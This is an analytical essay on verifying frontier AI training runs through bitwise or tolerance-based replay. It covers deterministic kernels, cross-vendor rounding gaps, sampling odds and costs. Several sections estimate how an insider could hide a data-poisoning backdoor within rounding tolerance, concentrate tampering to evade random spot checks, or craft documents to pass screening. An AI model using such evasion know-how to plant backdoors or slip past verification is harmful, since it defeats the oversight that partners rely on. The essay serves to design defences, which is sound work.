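### Developers who already train deterministically

Some developers make training deterministic for their own reasons. If the loss suddenly jumps, an engineer who can repeat the step exactly can look for the cause without wondering whether the problem will reappear. *DASH* (2026), which presents a faster way to schedule deterministic attention, describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry.

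The most detailed public account is *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a pair of mixture-of-experts models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek trained them on more than 32 trillion tokens. Its engineers wanted kernels that were both deterministic and batch-invariant, so that training and later use of the model would agree bit for bit. Besides giving each processor its own buffer in the backward pass of attention, they removed two other sources of variation:

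- In the backward pass of the experts, several GPUs could write to the same buffer on a receiving GPU, and whichever arrived first took the first position. Now each GPU works out the order of its tokens beforehand, and each sender has a separate part of the buffer.
- One matrix multiplication has an output only 24 columns wide, which is too small to keep a GPU busy unless several processors share each sum. The processors now save their partial results separately, and a second kernel adds them in a fixed order.

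The engineers also replaced cuBLAS with their own matrix library, which avoids splitting sums in most cases. They write that it matches or beats the speed of ordinary split-K kernels in most major scenarios, and that the whole set of kernels adds minimal overhead.

V4's training also shows how much a verifier would have to copy. To halve the traffic between GPUs, DeepSeek's software rounds the experts' gradients to 16 bits, choosing up or down at random. Each GPU then collects the contributions to its share of the gradient and adds them in 32 bits. The verifier needs the same random choices and the same order of addition. V4's optimizer, Muon, repeatedly multiplies whole gradient matrices, so its update step also contains long sums, unlike the update step in Adam, which is more common. Nobody seems to have published a replay of V4's training on a second cluster.

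Other developers don't have to write all this themselves, because NVIDIA's Megatron Core, a widely used library for training large models, has a deterministic mode. Rhyner and colleagues list its overhead as 2%, citing a 2026 paper by Aithal and colleagues, who tested it with 8-bit and 4-bit formats, whereas OPEN-1B's fixed order of addition made training five to seven times slower. But the mode guarantees a match only when a run is repeated with the same parallelism layout, as Xin (2026) notes in *MoE Pretraining*. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, using the mode in one training tool involves uninstalling FlashAttention-3, forcing NCCL to use rings and forbidding non-deterministic kernels. AMD offers a deterministic mode in its training software, so members could agree on AMD chips instead.

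An overhead of 2% can be consistent with a much larger slowdown in attention alone. *DASH* reports that FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode can lower throughput by up to 37.9%. Processors have to add their contributions in a set order, so those that finish early must wait. A kernel that loses 37.9% of its throughput takes 61% longer, but if it accounted for 5% of a training step, the whole step would take 3% longer. Longer texts would increase attention's share of the step and raise the overhead. *DASH* reduces the waiting by scheduling the work to suit the order of addition, which made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast on NVIDIA's H800. For expert layers, *Mixture-of-Kittens* (2026) describes a fully deterministic training kernel for NVIDIA's rack-sized systems.

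Reinforcement learning usually follows the main training run. The model writes answers, and the software then trains it on those answers according to how good they are, so an exact replay from the start must also reproduce the generated text. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports two independent reinforcement learning runs, on a model with 8 billion parameters, that produced identical curves. Making the text generation deterministic added about 34% to its running time. A project could avoid that overhead by logging the answers and replaying only the weight updates, but an insider could then log answers that the model never wrote.

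### How Meta finds faulty servers

Meta's checks for faulty chips also rely on exact repetition. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a job on about 32,000 GPUs in which numerical errors caused 37 interruptions. Meta's engineers traced all 37 to seven servers. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million.

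To find such servers, the engineers run the same short training job independently on many of them and compare the checkpoints. They fix the data, switch off FlashAttention's optimisations, make NVIDIA's cuDNN library use deterministic algorithms and disable its autotuner. A server whose checkpoint differs from the others is suspect. Because the healthy servers agree through the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer, this is better evidence for a verifier than tests on trained models, although it doesn't cover sums computed across servers.

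An honest run may also fail an exact replay because of a hardware fault. If a faulty GPU corrupted a gradient in the original run, a healthy verifier will not get the same result. Repeating the segment on a third machine would show that the verifier's hardware was sound, but not whether a fault or a person had changed the original. The partners would need to agree beforehand on how to handle such a segment. For example, the original cluster could go back to the last checkpoint that replays correctly, which would be a simple rule.

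### Replaying a large cluster on a small one

A partner state is unlikely to own as many chips as the original cluster contained. It can still copy the layout by running the original ranks (the numbered positions that chips held in the run) one after another.

Suppose that the original cluster had 1,024 GPUs, arranged as 32 replicas of the model with 32 GPUs each. Each replica filled four servers, with tensor parallelism inside a server and a pipeline between servers. A verifier with four servers of the same type could replay a step like this:

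1. Load the checkpoint and process replica 1's micro-batches, using that replica's random-number states. Save the gradient without updating the weights.
2. Go back to the same weights and do the same for each of the other 31 replicas.
3. Add the 32 gradients in the order the cluster used.
4. Update the weights once, and compare the hash of the new state with the recorded one.

Inside each replica, the matrices have their original shapes and the chips have their original neighbours. With the same software and settings, the libraries should select the same kernels and communication methods. The main practical advantage over emulation is that the verifier doesn't have to know how those kernels and methods add numbers. Only the sum across replicas needs a special program.

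That program has to follow the original collective operation exactly. In a ring, each segment of the gradient starts at a different replica. A verifier that processes four replicas in numerical order can add up the segment that starts at replica 1 as it goes. For the one that starts at replica 4, it has to store the contributions of replicas 1, 2 and 3 until replica 4 has finished. On average, with $R$ replicas, it has to store

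$$\frac{0 + 1 + \dots + (R-1)}{R} = \frac{R-1}{2}$$

full gradients, or 15.5 in the example with 32 replicas. For a model with a trillion weights and 32-bit gradients, this takes 62 terabytes, which fits on ordinary disks. The program must also round each partial sum to the format in which the GPUs passed it on. OPEN-1B's audit program needs much less storage because its designers chose the order of addition with a single device in mind.

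Replay is harder for a verifier with fewer chips than one replica used. If eight GPUs shared each matrix and the verifier has four, each of its GPUs must do the work of two ranks. The ranks combine partial sums in every layer, so the verifier can't run one rank from start to finish before starting the other. Each time the ranks combine sums, it has to save the first rank's partial result, load the second rank's share of the weights to compute the other, and then add all eight results in the original order. The verifier would need its own code to do this in place of the communication library.

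The small experiments look promising. EasyScale, which runs several logical workers in turn on one GPU, gives bit-identical results when the number of data-parallel GPUs changes. Rhyner and colleagues put its overhead at less than 1%, rising to 236% for image models when it also had to match results across different types of GPU, which supports the case for using a single type. Xin ran up to four ranks on one NVIDIA T4 and found in an initial check that repeated runs with the same layout were bit-identical. Changing the layout gave a model of similar quality but with noticeably different predictions. Both setups were far simpler than a frontier cluster, and Xin's models had at most 117 million parameters.

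The verifier must also feed each rank the right examples. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes a data loader that keeps each step's full batch identical when the number of GPUs changes. The verifier would still have to divide that batch into the original micro-batches.

The number of replicas may change during a very large run. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs. In their system, a replica with a failed GPU drops out while the others continue, and when it returns, it contributes a gradient of zero for one step while it catches up. The gradients added up at each step may therefore come from different replicas and different amounts of data. The original cluster would have to log which replicas took part in each step and commit to that log at the time. Otherwise an insider could later invent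 a failure to explain why some examples had no effect on the model.

### Scarce chips and old software

Export rules, shortages or price may prevent a member from buying the same type of chip. Running ranks in sequence reduces the number of chips it needs, and a close relative may be good enough, such as the H200 in place of the H100. The project could also buy spare servers along with the original cluster and distribute them to the members. None of this helps if the exporting government forbids the transfer, and a member that depends on the host for its chips is not a fully independent verifier.

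Another objection is that the chips and software go out of use within years. Yang and colleagues point out that PyTorch guarantees deterministic results only within one release on one platform. For matching results, Intel's mathematics library requires the same program, type of processor instructions and number of threads. A project would have to archive its compilers, drivers and libraries along with the checkpoints, and keep some working servers, because old software may not run on new chips. If members replay each segment soon after the original cluster commits to it, they can finish most of the checking while the hardware is still in service. An investigation ten years later, perhaps after somebody discovers a backdoor, might have to use emulation.

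### Flaws that both machines share

A replay on identical machines can't reveal an error that occurs on both. The cuBLAS bug that drops a few products from very long sums would produce the same wrong total in both runs, so the hashes would match. A malicious change to a library would go undetected in the same way if the verifier installs the copy the host supplies. A member that distrusts the vendor may also worry about the chip itself.

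Defenders of this view can reply that a replay is meant to show whether people departed from the agreed run, and that an accidental bug in the agreed software is not tampering. That reply is reasonable for the cuBLAS bug, but it doesn't cover malicious software. To guard against that, the verifier should obtain the vendor's software independently, check that its hashes match those of the host's copy, and compile any open-source parts itself. These steps would expose a library altered by the host, but not one the vendor had altered for everyone.

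To detect a fault shared by all chips of one type, a member needs different hardware. It could use identical chips for the exact check and also replay a few steps on another vendor's chips, accepting a close match. This second replay would probably catch a shared fault that changed the gradients substantially, but a subtle one could stay within the tolerance. Only emulation or exact arithmetic on independent hardware would have a good chance of finding a fault that small.

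### A data centre that all members have checked

Members could also share one facility for replays, so that each doesn't need its own chips. Harack and colleagues propose something similar in their 2025 report on verifying AI agreements between states. They would combine special verification hardware in ordinary data centres with a "mutually verified data center", which all sides have checked and which can run computations without revealing private information. They judge that states can't verify rules about computations in data centres today, but could after five years of serious effort.

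A joint project could use such a facility for the narrower task of checking whether the hashes match. The facility would hold a few dozen servers of the original type, load the committed checkpoints and data, and report the result to every member. If the project had encrypted its weights and split the key among its members, the members could agree to decrypt the weights only in the original cluster and in this facility. Members that cannot import the chips could send inspectors instead.

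The members would still have to trust the facility. Inspectors would need to follow the servers from delivery to installation and guard them afterwards, since someone could replace a part in an afternoon. They can't see inside a working chip, so they might take apart a random sample from each delivery. Whoever maintains the machines could become a new insider. The facility would also hold a second copy of the weights that a thief could target. A neutral site is preferable because the host can close a facility on its own territory.

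A member could test the facility without trusting its staff. It could submit a segment with one secretly altered document and see whether the facility reports a mismatch, which would expose a facility that approved everything. It could also pick a few small matrix multiplications at random, after the facility has committed to their results, and emulate them on its own computers. This would expose a facility that often computed something other than what it was supposed to. Both tests could easily miss a facility that cheated on only one segment.

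## Whether tampering could hide in the differences between honest runs

If a member's replay matches the original run bit for bit, there is no difference to explain. But a member that replays on different chips and accepts a close match has to decide whether rounding or an insider's tampering caused the difference. Advocates of accepting a close match think the member can usually tell. People who want exact sums, a fixed order or identical machines think an insider could hide tampering in the difference. Which view is right depends on how much honest runs differ and how small a change an insider needs to make.

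### From one bit to a different model

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), Summers and Dinneen changed a single weight of an image classifier by the smallest amount that 32-bit numbers allow, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. They trained the altered and original models identically. After three passes through the data, one model classified 41% of the test images correctly and the other 31%, but both finished at about 90%.

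Rounding noise had a similar effect. When Summers and Dinneen let runs differ only through the non-repeatable kernels in NVIDIA's cuDNN library, pairs of trained models disagreed on 10.5% of the test images. When they also varied the starting weights, the data order and everything else that is usually random, pairs disagreed on 10.7%.

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) multiplied one starting weight by 1.001. After 128 passes through the data, the altered and original models disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for models trained with different random seeds. Computing only the first step in 16-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic had a similar effect.

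Training can amplify such small differences from step to step. For a single weight and plain gradient descent, a gap of $\delta$ between two runs becomes roughly

$$(1 - \eta h)\,\delta$$

after one step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $h$ is the curvature of the loss. Where the loss curves gently upwards, the gap shrinks. Where it curves downwards, $h$ is negative and the gap grows. Growth of 1% per step would multiply the gap by about 21,000 in 1,000 steps.

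Real networks don't follow this formula for long. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that the distance between two runs did not grow exponentially. They trained an image classifier, altered a copy of it at a chosen moment, and continued both runs with the same data and no other randomness. To compare the finished models, they moved in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measured how far the loss rose on the way. A large rise means the two runs reached different solutions. Altering one weight at the start was enough to cause a large rise. The same change made 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect, and after the halfway point only very large changes, about a tenth the size of the starting weights, made a difference.

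Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, also found an early sensitive period in two image classifiers. It lasted about 2,500 steps in one and a few hundred in the other.

These results seem to conflict with another experiment by Summers and Dinneen. They trained models identically for the first 50 of 500 passes and only then let a source of randomness vary. Final accuracy varied almost as much as when that source varied from the start. The results probably differ because Summers and Dinneen's randomness continued until the end of training, while Kwok and colleagues made only one change. The two experiments also measured different things. A replay on another vendor's chips is closer to Summers and Dinneen's experiment, because the chips introduce tiny rounding differences at every step.

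It is also unclear how far this stability later in training extends to language models. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned language models, longer pre-training sometimes made them more sensitive to small changes. On two language tasks, the version of one model with the most pre-training was the least stable. A verifier can expect replays of late segments to drift less than replays from the start, but it should measure the drift for its own model.

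### Ordinary 4-bit training on two vendors' chips

Rhyner and colleagues also trained the same model with ordinary MXFP4 software on AMD's and NVIDIA's chips, for comparison with CertiSum, their method for exact 4-bit sums. The median gap in loss was 0.75% on web text and 1.19% on computer code, and the largest gaps were 13.34% and 20.10%.

One GPU and four GPUs gave identical losses on each vendor's chips, so the gap came from the chips and their libraries rather than the layout. Two independent clusters might well differ more, because both runs used the same lookup tables and rounding rules outside matrix multiplication and attention, and different vendors' software would not normally share these.

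Changing the layout also caused drift. In the test where the layout changed every 40 steps, a version of the software without exact sums matched an uninterrupted one-GPU run until the first change, then diverged at the next step. The gap later reached 4.2% on web text and 3.0% on code.

These gaps look far larger than the industry figures, such as Meta's 0.3% between AMD and NVIDIA chips. Much of the difference probably comes from the size of the batch. Each step of the cross-vendor test used one sequence of 4,096 tokens, while a step of a large run averages the loss over millions. If the gaps in different sequences were independent, averaging over 1,152 sequences would reduce 0.75% to

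$$\frac{0.75\%}{\sqrt{1152}} \approx 0.02\%.$$

In practice it would shrink less, because a difference in the weights can shift the loss on every sequence in the same direction.

A small batch can also produce extreme percentages. A gap of 0.02 is less than 1% of a loss of 2.5 but 20% of a loss of 0.1, which is plausible for a repetitive piece of code. Rhyner and colleagues report every step without smoothing, whereas positive and negative gaps could cancel in Ant Group's average. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's average absolute gaps of 0.39% to 1.2% are more comparable, and a median of 0.75% is within that range.

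The 4-bit format probably matters too. Rhyner and colleagues had a trained model answer 32 questions, first one at a time on one GPU and then in batches of four on four GPUs. All 32 answers changed with ordinary MXFP4 arithmetic, compared with seven with 16-bit arithmetic in PyTorch's deterministic mode.

A verifier therefore can't take its tolerance from a published comparison. With Meta's 0.3%, it would reject many honest steps in a small 4-bit replay, and with a limit of 20%, it would accept almost anything. Comparing 200 steps also doesn't show how far two vendors' runs would drift apart over a whole training run.

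### Why the starting point matters

A verifier can learn little from comparing the final weights of two whole runs if honest runs can end almost as far apart as runs with different seeds. A large distance might come from a planted document or from a different GPU. In the rounding-log experiments, however, models trained on different GPUs ended up much closer together than models that saw the data in a different order. Even then, a verifier might detect reshuffled data but miss one changed document.

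Comparing behaviour has a similar weakness. Jordan trained 1,000 image classifiers with the same recipe and estimated how much their true accuracy varied. The standard deviation was only 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs, but 0.257 on sketches, which differed from the training images. So honest models vary most on unusual inputs, which is what backdoor triggers usually are. *OVIG* also describes how a training provider could make small changes that are aimed at a particular result, preserve overall performance, and might be missed by checks on the final model.

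Whole-run losses can be more useful when the hardware is the same. On one model, Wen and colleagues found that repeated runs had losses within 0.02% of each other. When a fault made the optimizer lose its step count after a restart, the gap rose to 3.7%. But a fault can take a long time to affect the loss. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault in tensor-parallelism software that took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to produce a 3% gap.

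*TTrace* finds such faults in a single step. The trusted program and the program under test start with the same weights and examples, so earlier drift can't affect the comparison. To estimate how much rounding to expect, the software runs the trusted program twice, changing the inputs by about one rounding error the second time. The gap between these runs at each layer gives a separate limit for each intermediate result. Where the program under test exceeds a limit, the software can also feed both programs identical inputs at every layer, which stops errors from carrying over and shows which layer is faulty. Jiang and colleagues used it to find 11 known bugs and three new ones in NVIDIA's Megatron software.

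A verifier could use the same approach, but the original cluster would have to save intermediate results for the steps being checked. Otherwise, the verifier can compare only the states before and after those steps. The comparison should include the optimizer state, because rounding can hide a change in the weights. In one run that Wen and colleagues examined, 92% of sampled weights that should have changed in a step kept their old values, because the updates were too small for the 16-bit format.

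In *SciCheck*, the verifier sets the error limit by re-running segments of its own honest training and multiplying the largest error by a safety margin. A largest error of 0.5% and a margin of three would give a limit of 1.5%. But if the verifier measured errors only on its own chips, the limit would not account for differences between vendors. Honest segments might then fail, and the verifier would be tempted to widen the margin until they passed.

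### One replaced sequence in a batch of 1,152

Suppose an insider trains on a batch with one poisoned sequence but records the clean sequence that should have been there. The verifier replays the clean batch, so the gap it measures includes the effect of the replacement as well as the rounding. If that gap is below the limit, the verifier accepts the step and starts the next segment from the cluster's own checkpoint, which already contains the effect of the poison.

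OPEN-1B's batches in the main part of its run contained 1,152 sequences of 4,096 tokens each. One sequence is therefore 0.09% of the batch, but its effect on the gradient can be much larger. The batch gradient $g$ is the average of the sequences' own gradients $g_i$. Replacing one of them, $g_j$, by $g'_j$ changes the average by

$$\Delta = \frac{g'_j - g_j}{1152}.$$

Suppose that both gradients are $r$ times as long as the batch gradient and point in unrelated directions. The relative change, which is the error $s$ that Amazon's step check measures, is then

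$$s = \frac{\lVert \Delta \rVert_2}{\lVert g \rVert_2} = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,r}{1152}.$$

If every sequence's gradient pointed in the same direction, $r$ would be 1. In practice, the directions partly differ, and averaging cancels much of the difference, so the batch gradient is shorter than a typical sequence's gradient. If the gradients had almost nothing in common, $r$ would be about the square root of 1,152, or 34.

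For the noise floor, a reasonable starting point is the rounding of the gradient itself. *FORGE* (2026), which presents a way to save memory in training, puts the error from storing each weight's gradient in bfloat16 at about $2^{-8}$, or 0.4%. With Amazon's rule, a step would then fail if its error exceeded four times that, or 1.6%:

| Length of one sequence's gradient, relative to the batch gradient ($r$) | Change in the batch gradient | Compared with the floor of 0.4% and the limit of 1.6% |
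|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12% | below the floor |
| 3 | 0.37% | about the same as the floor |
| 10 | 1.2% | above the floor, but passes |
| 34 | 4.2% | fails |

Engineers have little reason to make a batch so large that its sequences mostly repeat one another, so $r$ may often be 10 or more. Assuming $r = 1$ would suggest that noise always hides the effect of a single sequence, which is probably too pessimistic. Early in training, $r$ is likely to be smaller, because almost any text then teaches the model the same basic things.

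The limit could also be tighter, because 0.4% is roughly the worst-case error for a single number. If the rounding errors were spread evenly, the error of the whole gradient would be nearer 0.15%, and a limit of 0.6% would catch the replacement once $r$ reached about 5.

However, a planted document may be much shorter than a sequence. If it replaced only 512 of the 4,096 tokens, the change would be at most about 1.5%, even if different stretches of text had nothing in common. That would be just under a limit of 1.6%.

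Rounding in the forward and backward passes can also make the floor much higher. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) reports measurements on the language model Gemma-4-12B, mostly with prompts that contain images. The model's internal values in 16-bit arithmetic typically differed from those in 32-bit arithmetic by 0.3% to 1.3%, depending on the layer. In the lower layers, much smaller disturbances were enough to spoil most of the gradients, so the 16-bit gradient there carried almost no information about the 32-bit one. Two 16-bit runs on different chips might agree better than a 16-bit and a 32-bit run. But if a model's lower layers are this sensitive, a tolerance wide enough for honest runs would be useless for detecting tampering there.

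Tampering is even harder to detect when checkpoints are further apart. Gensyn published a checkpoint of OPEN-1B every 100 steps, so a single sequence is one of 115,200 between checkpoints. If all 100 updates pointed the same way, the weights would move 100 times as far as in one step, and a 4.2% change to one update would be 0.04% of the total movement. If the updates pointed in unrelated directions, the weights would move about ten times as far, and the change would be 0.4%. Either would be hard to distinguish from rounding.

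A verifier can improve its chances by comparing small groups of weights rather than one overall distance. For example, if a model uses the table that turns tokens into vectors only for input, a token that doesn't appear in the batch has a gradient of exactly zero. If an insider planted a document containing a rare token, that token would have a gradient where an honest run has none, and rounding couldn't explain the difference. This check would not catch a planted document that used only common words.

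### Forged records and small amounts of poison

According to Srivastava and colleagues, two papers show that proof-of-learning records can be forged, because the check has to allow for hardware noise. They are a 2022 paper by Thudi and colleagues and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023) by Fang and colleagues.

A joint project would be harder to deceive if the cluster had to publish its hashes during the run, because an insider couldn't wait until the end and then look for a record that fits the finished weights. But the insider could still train on one batch and record another, as in the estimate above. The forgeries show that passing a tolerance check doesn't prove that the recorded data produced the weights.

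An insider may also need very little poisoned data. Souly and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor with 250 documents and found that the number needed stayed nearly constant as models grew, even though larger models trained on more clean text. The backdoor they tested during initial training simply made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. A backdoor that made a model loyal to one government would be more complicated and might require more documents.

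Tampering is therefore easier to hide in a larger run. Larger runs generally use larger batches, so one document has less effect on each gradient, while the rounding error of a 16-bit number stays the same. With ten times as many sequences in a batch, the largest change in the table would fall from 4.2% to 1.3%, which would pass. If an insider spread 250 poisoned documents over OPEN-1B's 80,957 steps, each in a different step, only one step in 324 would contain one. A verifier would therefore need to set a narrow tolerance and replay nearly every step.

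### How much an insider could do within the tolerance

Defenders of a close match reply that hiding a backdoor within the limits of a numerical check is much harder than producing an error of the permitted size. Most small changes to a model's billions of weights do nothing useful for an insider. To plant a backdoor, the insider has to find changes that teach the model a particular behaviour, survive the rest of training and stay under the limit at every step that someone might check.

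This is a good argument against assuming that every difference between honest runs could hide tampering, but it is weaker against an insider who can tamper at many steps. If a check allowed an error of 1% and an insider pushed the gradient by that much in the same direction at every step of a run as long as OPEN-1B, the pushes would add up to about 810 full gradients.

A verifier can guard against this by keeping a running total of the gaps between the original and recomputed results. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes such a scheme for private training on older GPUs, in which a trusted processor recomputes some of the steps. The processor adds each ordinary gap to the total and stops the run when the total exceeds a budget. It recomputes steps with unusually large gaps in 64-bit arithmetic. An insider who repeatedly keeps the gap just small enough to count as ordinary therefore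 uses up the budget, while honest runs use only a small part of it.

Whether this would stop 250 documents is another matter. Suppose that honest steps have a gap of 0.2%, that the limit for one step is 1%, and that the verifier checks 10,000 steps. An honest run would use 2,000 percentage points, so the verifier might set the budget at 2,500. An insider who caused a gap of 0.9% at every step would exhaust it after about 2,800 steps. But an insider who did so at only 250 steps would use

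$$9750 \times 0.2 + 250 \times 0.9 = 2175$$

points and pass. The ledger is good at catching steady pressure but poor at catching a few brief interventions.

More precise arithmetic can remove the verifier's own rounding errors, but not those of the original cluster, which are already in the recorded state. The verifier could try to work out which errors the cluster's chips would have made, but that would mean emulating the chips.

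Nobody appears to have published a test of the most important case, in which someone plants a few hundred documents in a large language model's training data and a verifier on another vendor's chips compares single steps. Until such a test exists, a partner state can reasonably use a close match to check for gross tampering, but has little reason to rely on it against a patient insider.

### What identical bits leave open

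Requiring a bitwise match removes the tolerance in which tampering could hide. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a system for checking fine-tuning by an outside provider, exactly reproduced all 2,100 tested steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. An insider who swapped even one short document would almost certainly change some bit of the weights or optimizer state, so the hashes would differ.

The match shows that the declared code, data and settings turn the declared starting state into the recorded result, but it doesn't show that any of these inputs is harmless. If the official dataset is poisoned, the original cluster and the verifier will both train on it and get the same poisoned model. *ReplayAudit* includes this case in its simulated attacks as a "committed-poison negative control", presumably meaning that replay should find nothing wrong. Replay would also miss a malicious rule in the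 approved code, or a starting checkpoint that somebody altered before the replay begins. Members can guard against an altered checkpoint by generating the initial weights from an agreed random seed and replaying from there.

The data is harder to check, because no one can read trillions of tokens. A project would have to rely on automated screening, and an insider could write documents that pass it. An insider who helped run the screening might test drafts against it until some passed.

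Since a replay can't reveal such documents, the members would have to control who can add data, screen it with several independent tools, and test the finished model.

An exact replay would still help if someone later discovered bad behaviour in the model. Investigators would know the cause was in the declared data, code or starting weights, not in an unrecorded change to the run. They could remove suspect documents, retrain from an earlier checkpoint and see whether the behaviour disappeared.

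## What an exact replay costs at frontier scale

The main objection to requiring identical bits is the extra computing time. A verifier has to repeat the computation whether it requires an exact match or accepts a close one, but an exact match also requires the original cluster to run slower software, the verifier to do additional work, or both.

### Who pays, and how much

The table shows this extra cost for each method. The developers used different baselines, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

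| Method | Who bears the overhead | Slowdown | Largest demonstration | Chips covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same type of chip, deterministic mode | both | 2% for NVIDIA's training library | DeepSeek's V4, 1.6 trillion parameters, with its own deterministic kernels; no published replay on a second cluster | one type at a time |
| Exact sums (CertiSum) | both | 12–61% over ordinary 4-bit training | 14 billion parameters, 4 GPUs | AMD and NVIDIA |
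| Rounding logs | both | trainer 1.2–1.4 times as long, verifier 1.3–1.7 times, probably against a slow 64-bit baseline | 117 million parameters, 1 GPU | three NVIDIA types |
| Fixed order of sums (OPEN-1B) | both | 5.2–6.8 times as long as ordinary PyTorch, before hashing | 1.6 billion parameters, 48 GPUs | NVIDIA for training; also Apple chips and ordinary processors for the audit |
| Emulation | verifier | at least 10 times the arithmetic, by estimate | forward pass of a model with 4 billion parameters; no training | NVIDIA chips, emulated on ordinary processors |

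Rhyner and colleagues report the 2% figure second-hand, and it doesn't include the cost of buying matching chips. No method has yet worked both at frontier scale and across vendors.

The cheapest method also depends on how much of the run the verifier checks. CertiSum slows down every step of the original run, even those that nobody replays, whereas an emulator slows down only the steps that the verifier checks. Suppose that an ordinary run costs 1 and the verifier replays a share $s$ of it. If exact sums have an overhead of $o$, and emulating a step costs $e$ times as much as computing it normally, the partners pay the following on top of the ordinary run:

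$$\text{exact sums: } o + s(1+o) \qquad \text{emulation: } es$$

Cankaya's minimum for $e$, the compute emulation needs relative to an ordinary run, is 10. At that minimum, if exact sums add 12% to 60% to a run's compute ($o$ between 0.12 and 0.6), emulation uses less compute overall only when the verifier checks less than about 1% to 7% of the run. A full replay would take as much compute as ten ordinary runs with emulation, compared with 1.2 to 2.2 with exact sums, including the overhead they add to the original run.

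Cryptographic proofs of correct training would let the verifier skip the replay, but Arun and colleagues estimate that producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much compute as the original computation. At that ratio, a cluster that trained a model in 100 days would need about 2,700 years to produce the proof.

### From OPEN-1B to a frontier run

A typical step in the main part of OPEN-1B's run took 28 seconds on 48 H100s, equivalent to 22 minutes on one. The whole run took 27.8 days, so a single H100 would need a little over three and a half years. These figures include time spent hashing and waiting for the slow network, so they are higher than the 15 minutes and two years that Donaghy and colleagues' single-server test suggested.

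*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), an NVIDIA report revised in March 2026, puts the training of a frontier model at tens to hundreds of yottaflops, where a yottaflop is $10^{24}$ operations. A run of $10^{26}$ operations is within this range, though some current runs may well be larger. OPEN-1B took about $4 \times 10^{21}$ operations, 25,000 times fewer than a run of $10^{26}$.

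An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ 16-bit operations per second at its peak, and ordinary PyTorch reached 40% of that on one server in the OPEN-1B comparison. At that rate, a single H100 would need

$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.4 \times 10^{15}} = 2.5 \times 10^{11} \text{ seconds},$$

or about 7,900 years. A cluster of 29,000 could finish in 100 days. A verifier with a tenth as many chips would need 1,000 days to replay the run, before any overhead:

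| Method | Original run | Full replay with a tenth of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software, no exact match | 100 days | 2.7 years |
| Same type of chip, deterministic mode | 102 days | 2.8 years |
| Exact sums | 112–161 days | 3.1–4.4 years |
| Fixed order of sums | 520–680 days | 14–19 years |
| Emulation at 10 times the work | 100 days | 27 years |

These figures are extrapolations from much smaller tests, and they leave out rounding logs because nobody has compared them with normal training. The emulation figure is the most optimistic, since it assumes the verifier's hardware is as fast as the original chips. With the unoptimised simulator that Badash and colleagues ran on an Apple M4 Pro, the matrix multiplications alone would take about a billion processor-years.

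Even 2.8 years is too long for a check that should come before anyone uses the model. The verifier can start on each segment as soon as the cluster has committed to it, but it would have checked only about a tenth of the run by the time training ended.

### Checking a sample of steps

A verifier can finish much sooner if it checks only some steps, chosen at random. If a fraction $f$ of the steps was altered, $m$ random checks will find at least one of them with probability

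$$1 - (1-f)^m.$$

If an insider altered 1% of the steps, replaying 299 randomly chosen steps would give a 95% chance of detecting it, regardless of the run's length. In a frontier run of 100,000 steps, those replays would be about 0.3% of the work. The verifier with a tenth of the chips could finish them in about three days, provided it had a checkpoint from just before each chosen step.

This formula allows the verifier to draw the same step twice. *ReplayAudit* gives the exact probability for draws without repeats, where $k$ of $N$ steps were altered:

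$$1 - \binom{N-k}{m} \Big/ \binom{N}{m}$$

For a single altered step, this is simply $m/N$. For OPEN-1B's 80,957 steps, the results are:

| Altered steps | Checks needed for a 95% chance | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 810 (1%) | 298 | 0.4% |
| 250 | about 960 | 1.2% |
| 10 | about 21,000 | 26% |
| 1 | 76,910 | 95% |

An insider who expects random checks therefore has good reason to confine the tampering to as few steps as possible. If the insider overwrites some weights between two steps, the record breaks in only one place. The cluster computes all the later steps correctly from the altered weights, so a verifier that starts from later checkpoints will find nothing wrong. An insider could also fit 250 poisoned documents into a single OPEN-1B batch of 1,152 sequences, although a backdoor learned in one step might not survive the rest of training.

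Each spot check of training also takes far more computation than a spot check of a model's answers, which is the use Cankaya had in mind. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 sampled conversations would take $3.8 \times 10^{18}$ operations, while a single step of the frontier run takes $10^{21}$, about 260 times as many.

If checkpoints are far apart, the verifier also has to replay the steps between a checkpoint and the step it chose. Gensyn saved an OPEN-1B checkpoint every 100 steps, so checking a randomly chosen step takes 50.5 step replays on average, including the step itself. The 298 checks for 810 altered steps would require about 15,000 step replays. If the altered steps were scattered at random, the verifier could replay three whole segments between checkpoints, or 300 steps, and still have a 95% chance of catching at least one. But if the insider packed all 810 altered steps into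 nine neighbouring segments, the verifier would have to replay 229 of the run's 810 segments, or 28% of the run, for the same chance.

*ReplayAudit* tries to improve the odds by checking unusual steps more often. It ranks steps by how much the loss changed and how far the weights moved, and draws more of its checks from the top of the list. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this reduced audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests for changes to the learning rate. In a test for skipped updates, it made the audit 38% longer, because the skipped steps didn't look unusual. A few poisoned documents probably wouldn't stand out either. The ranking also relies on figures supplied by the host, and the researchers used their knowledge of each attack to decide how many steps to check, which a real verifier couldn't do.

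### Dividing the steps among members

Full coverage becomes realistic if several members share the work. Ten members, each with a tenth of the original capacity, could together replay the frontier run in about 100 days, keeping pace with the training.

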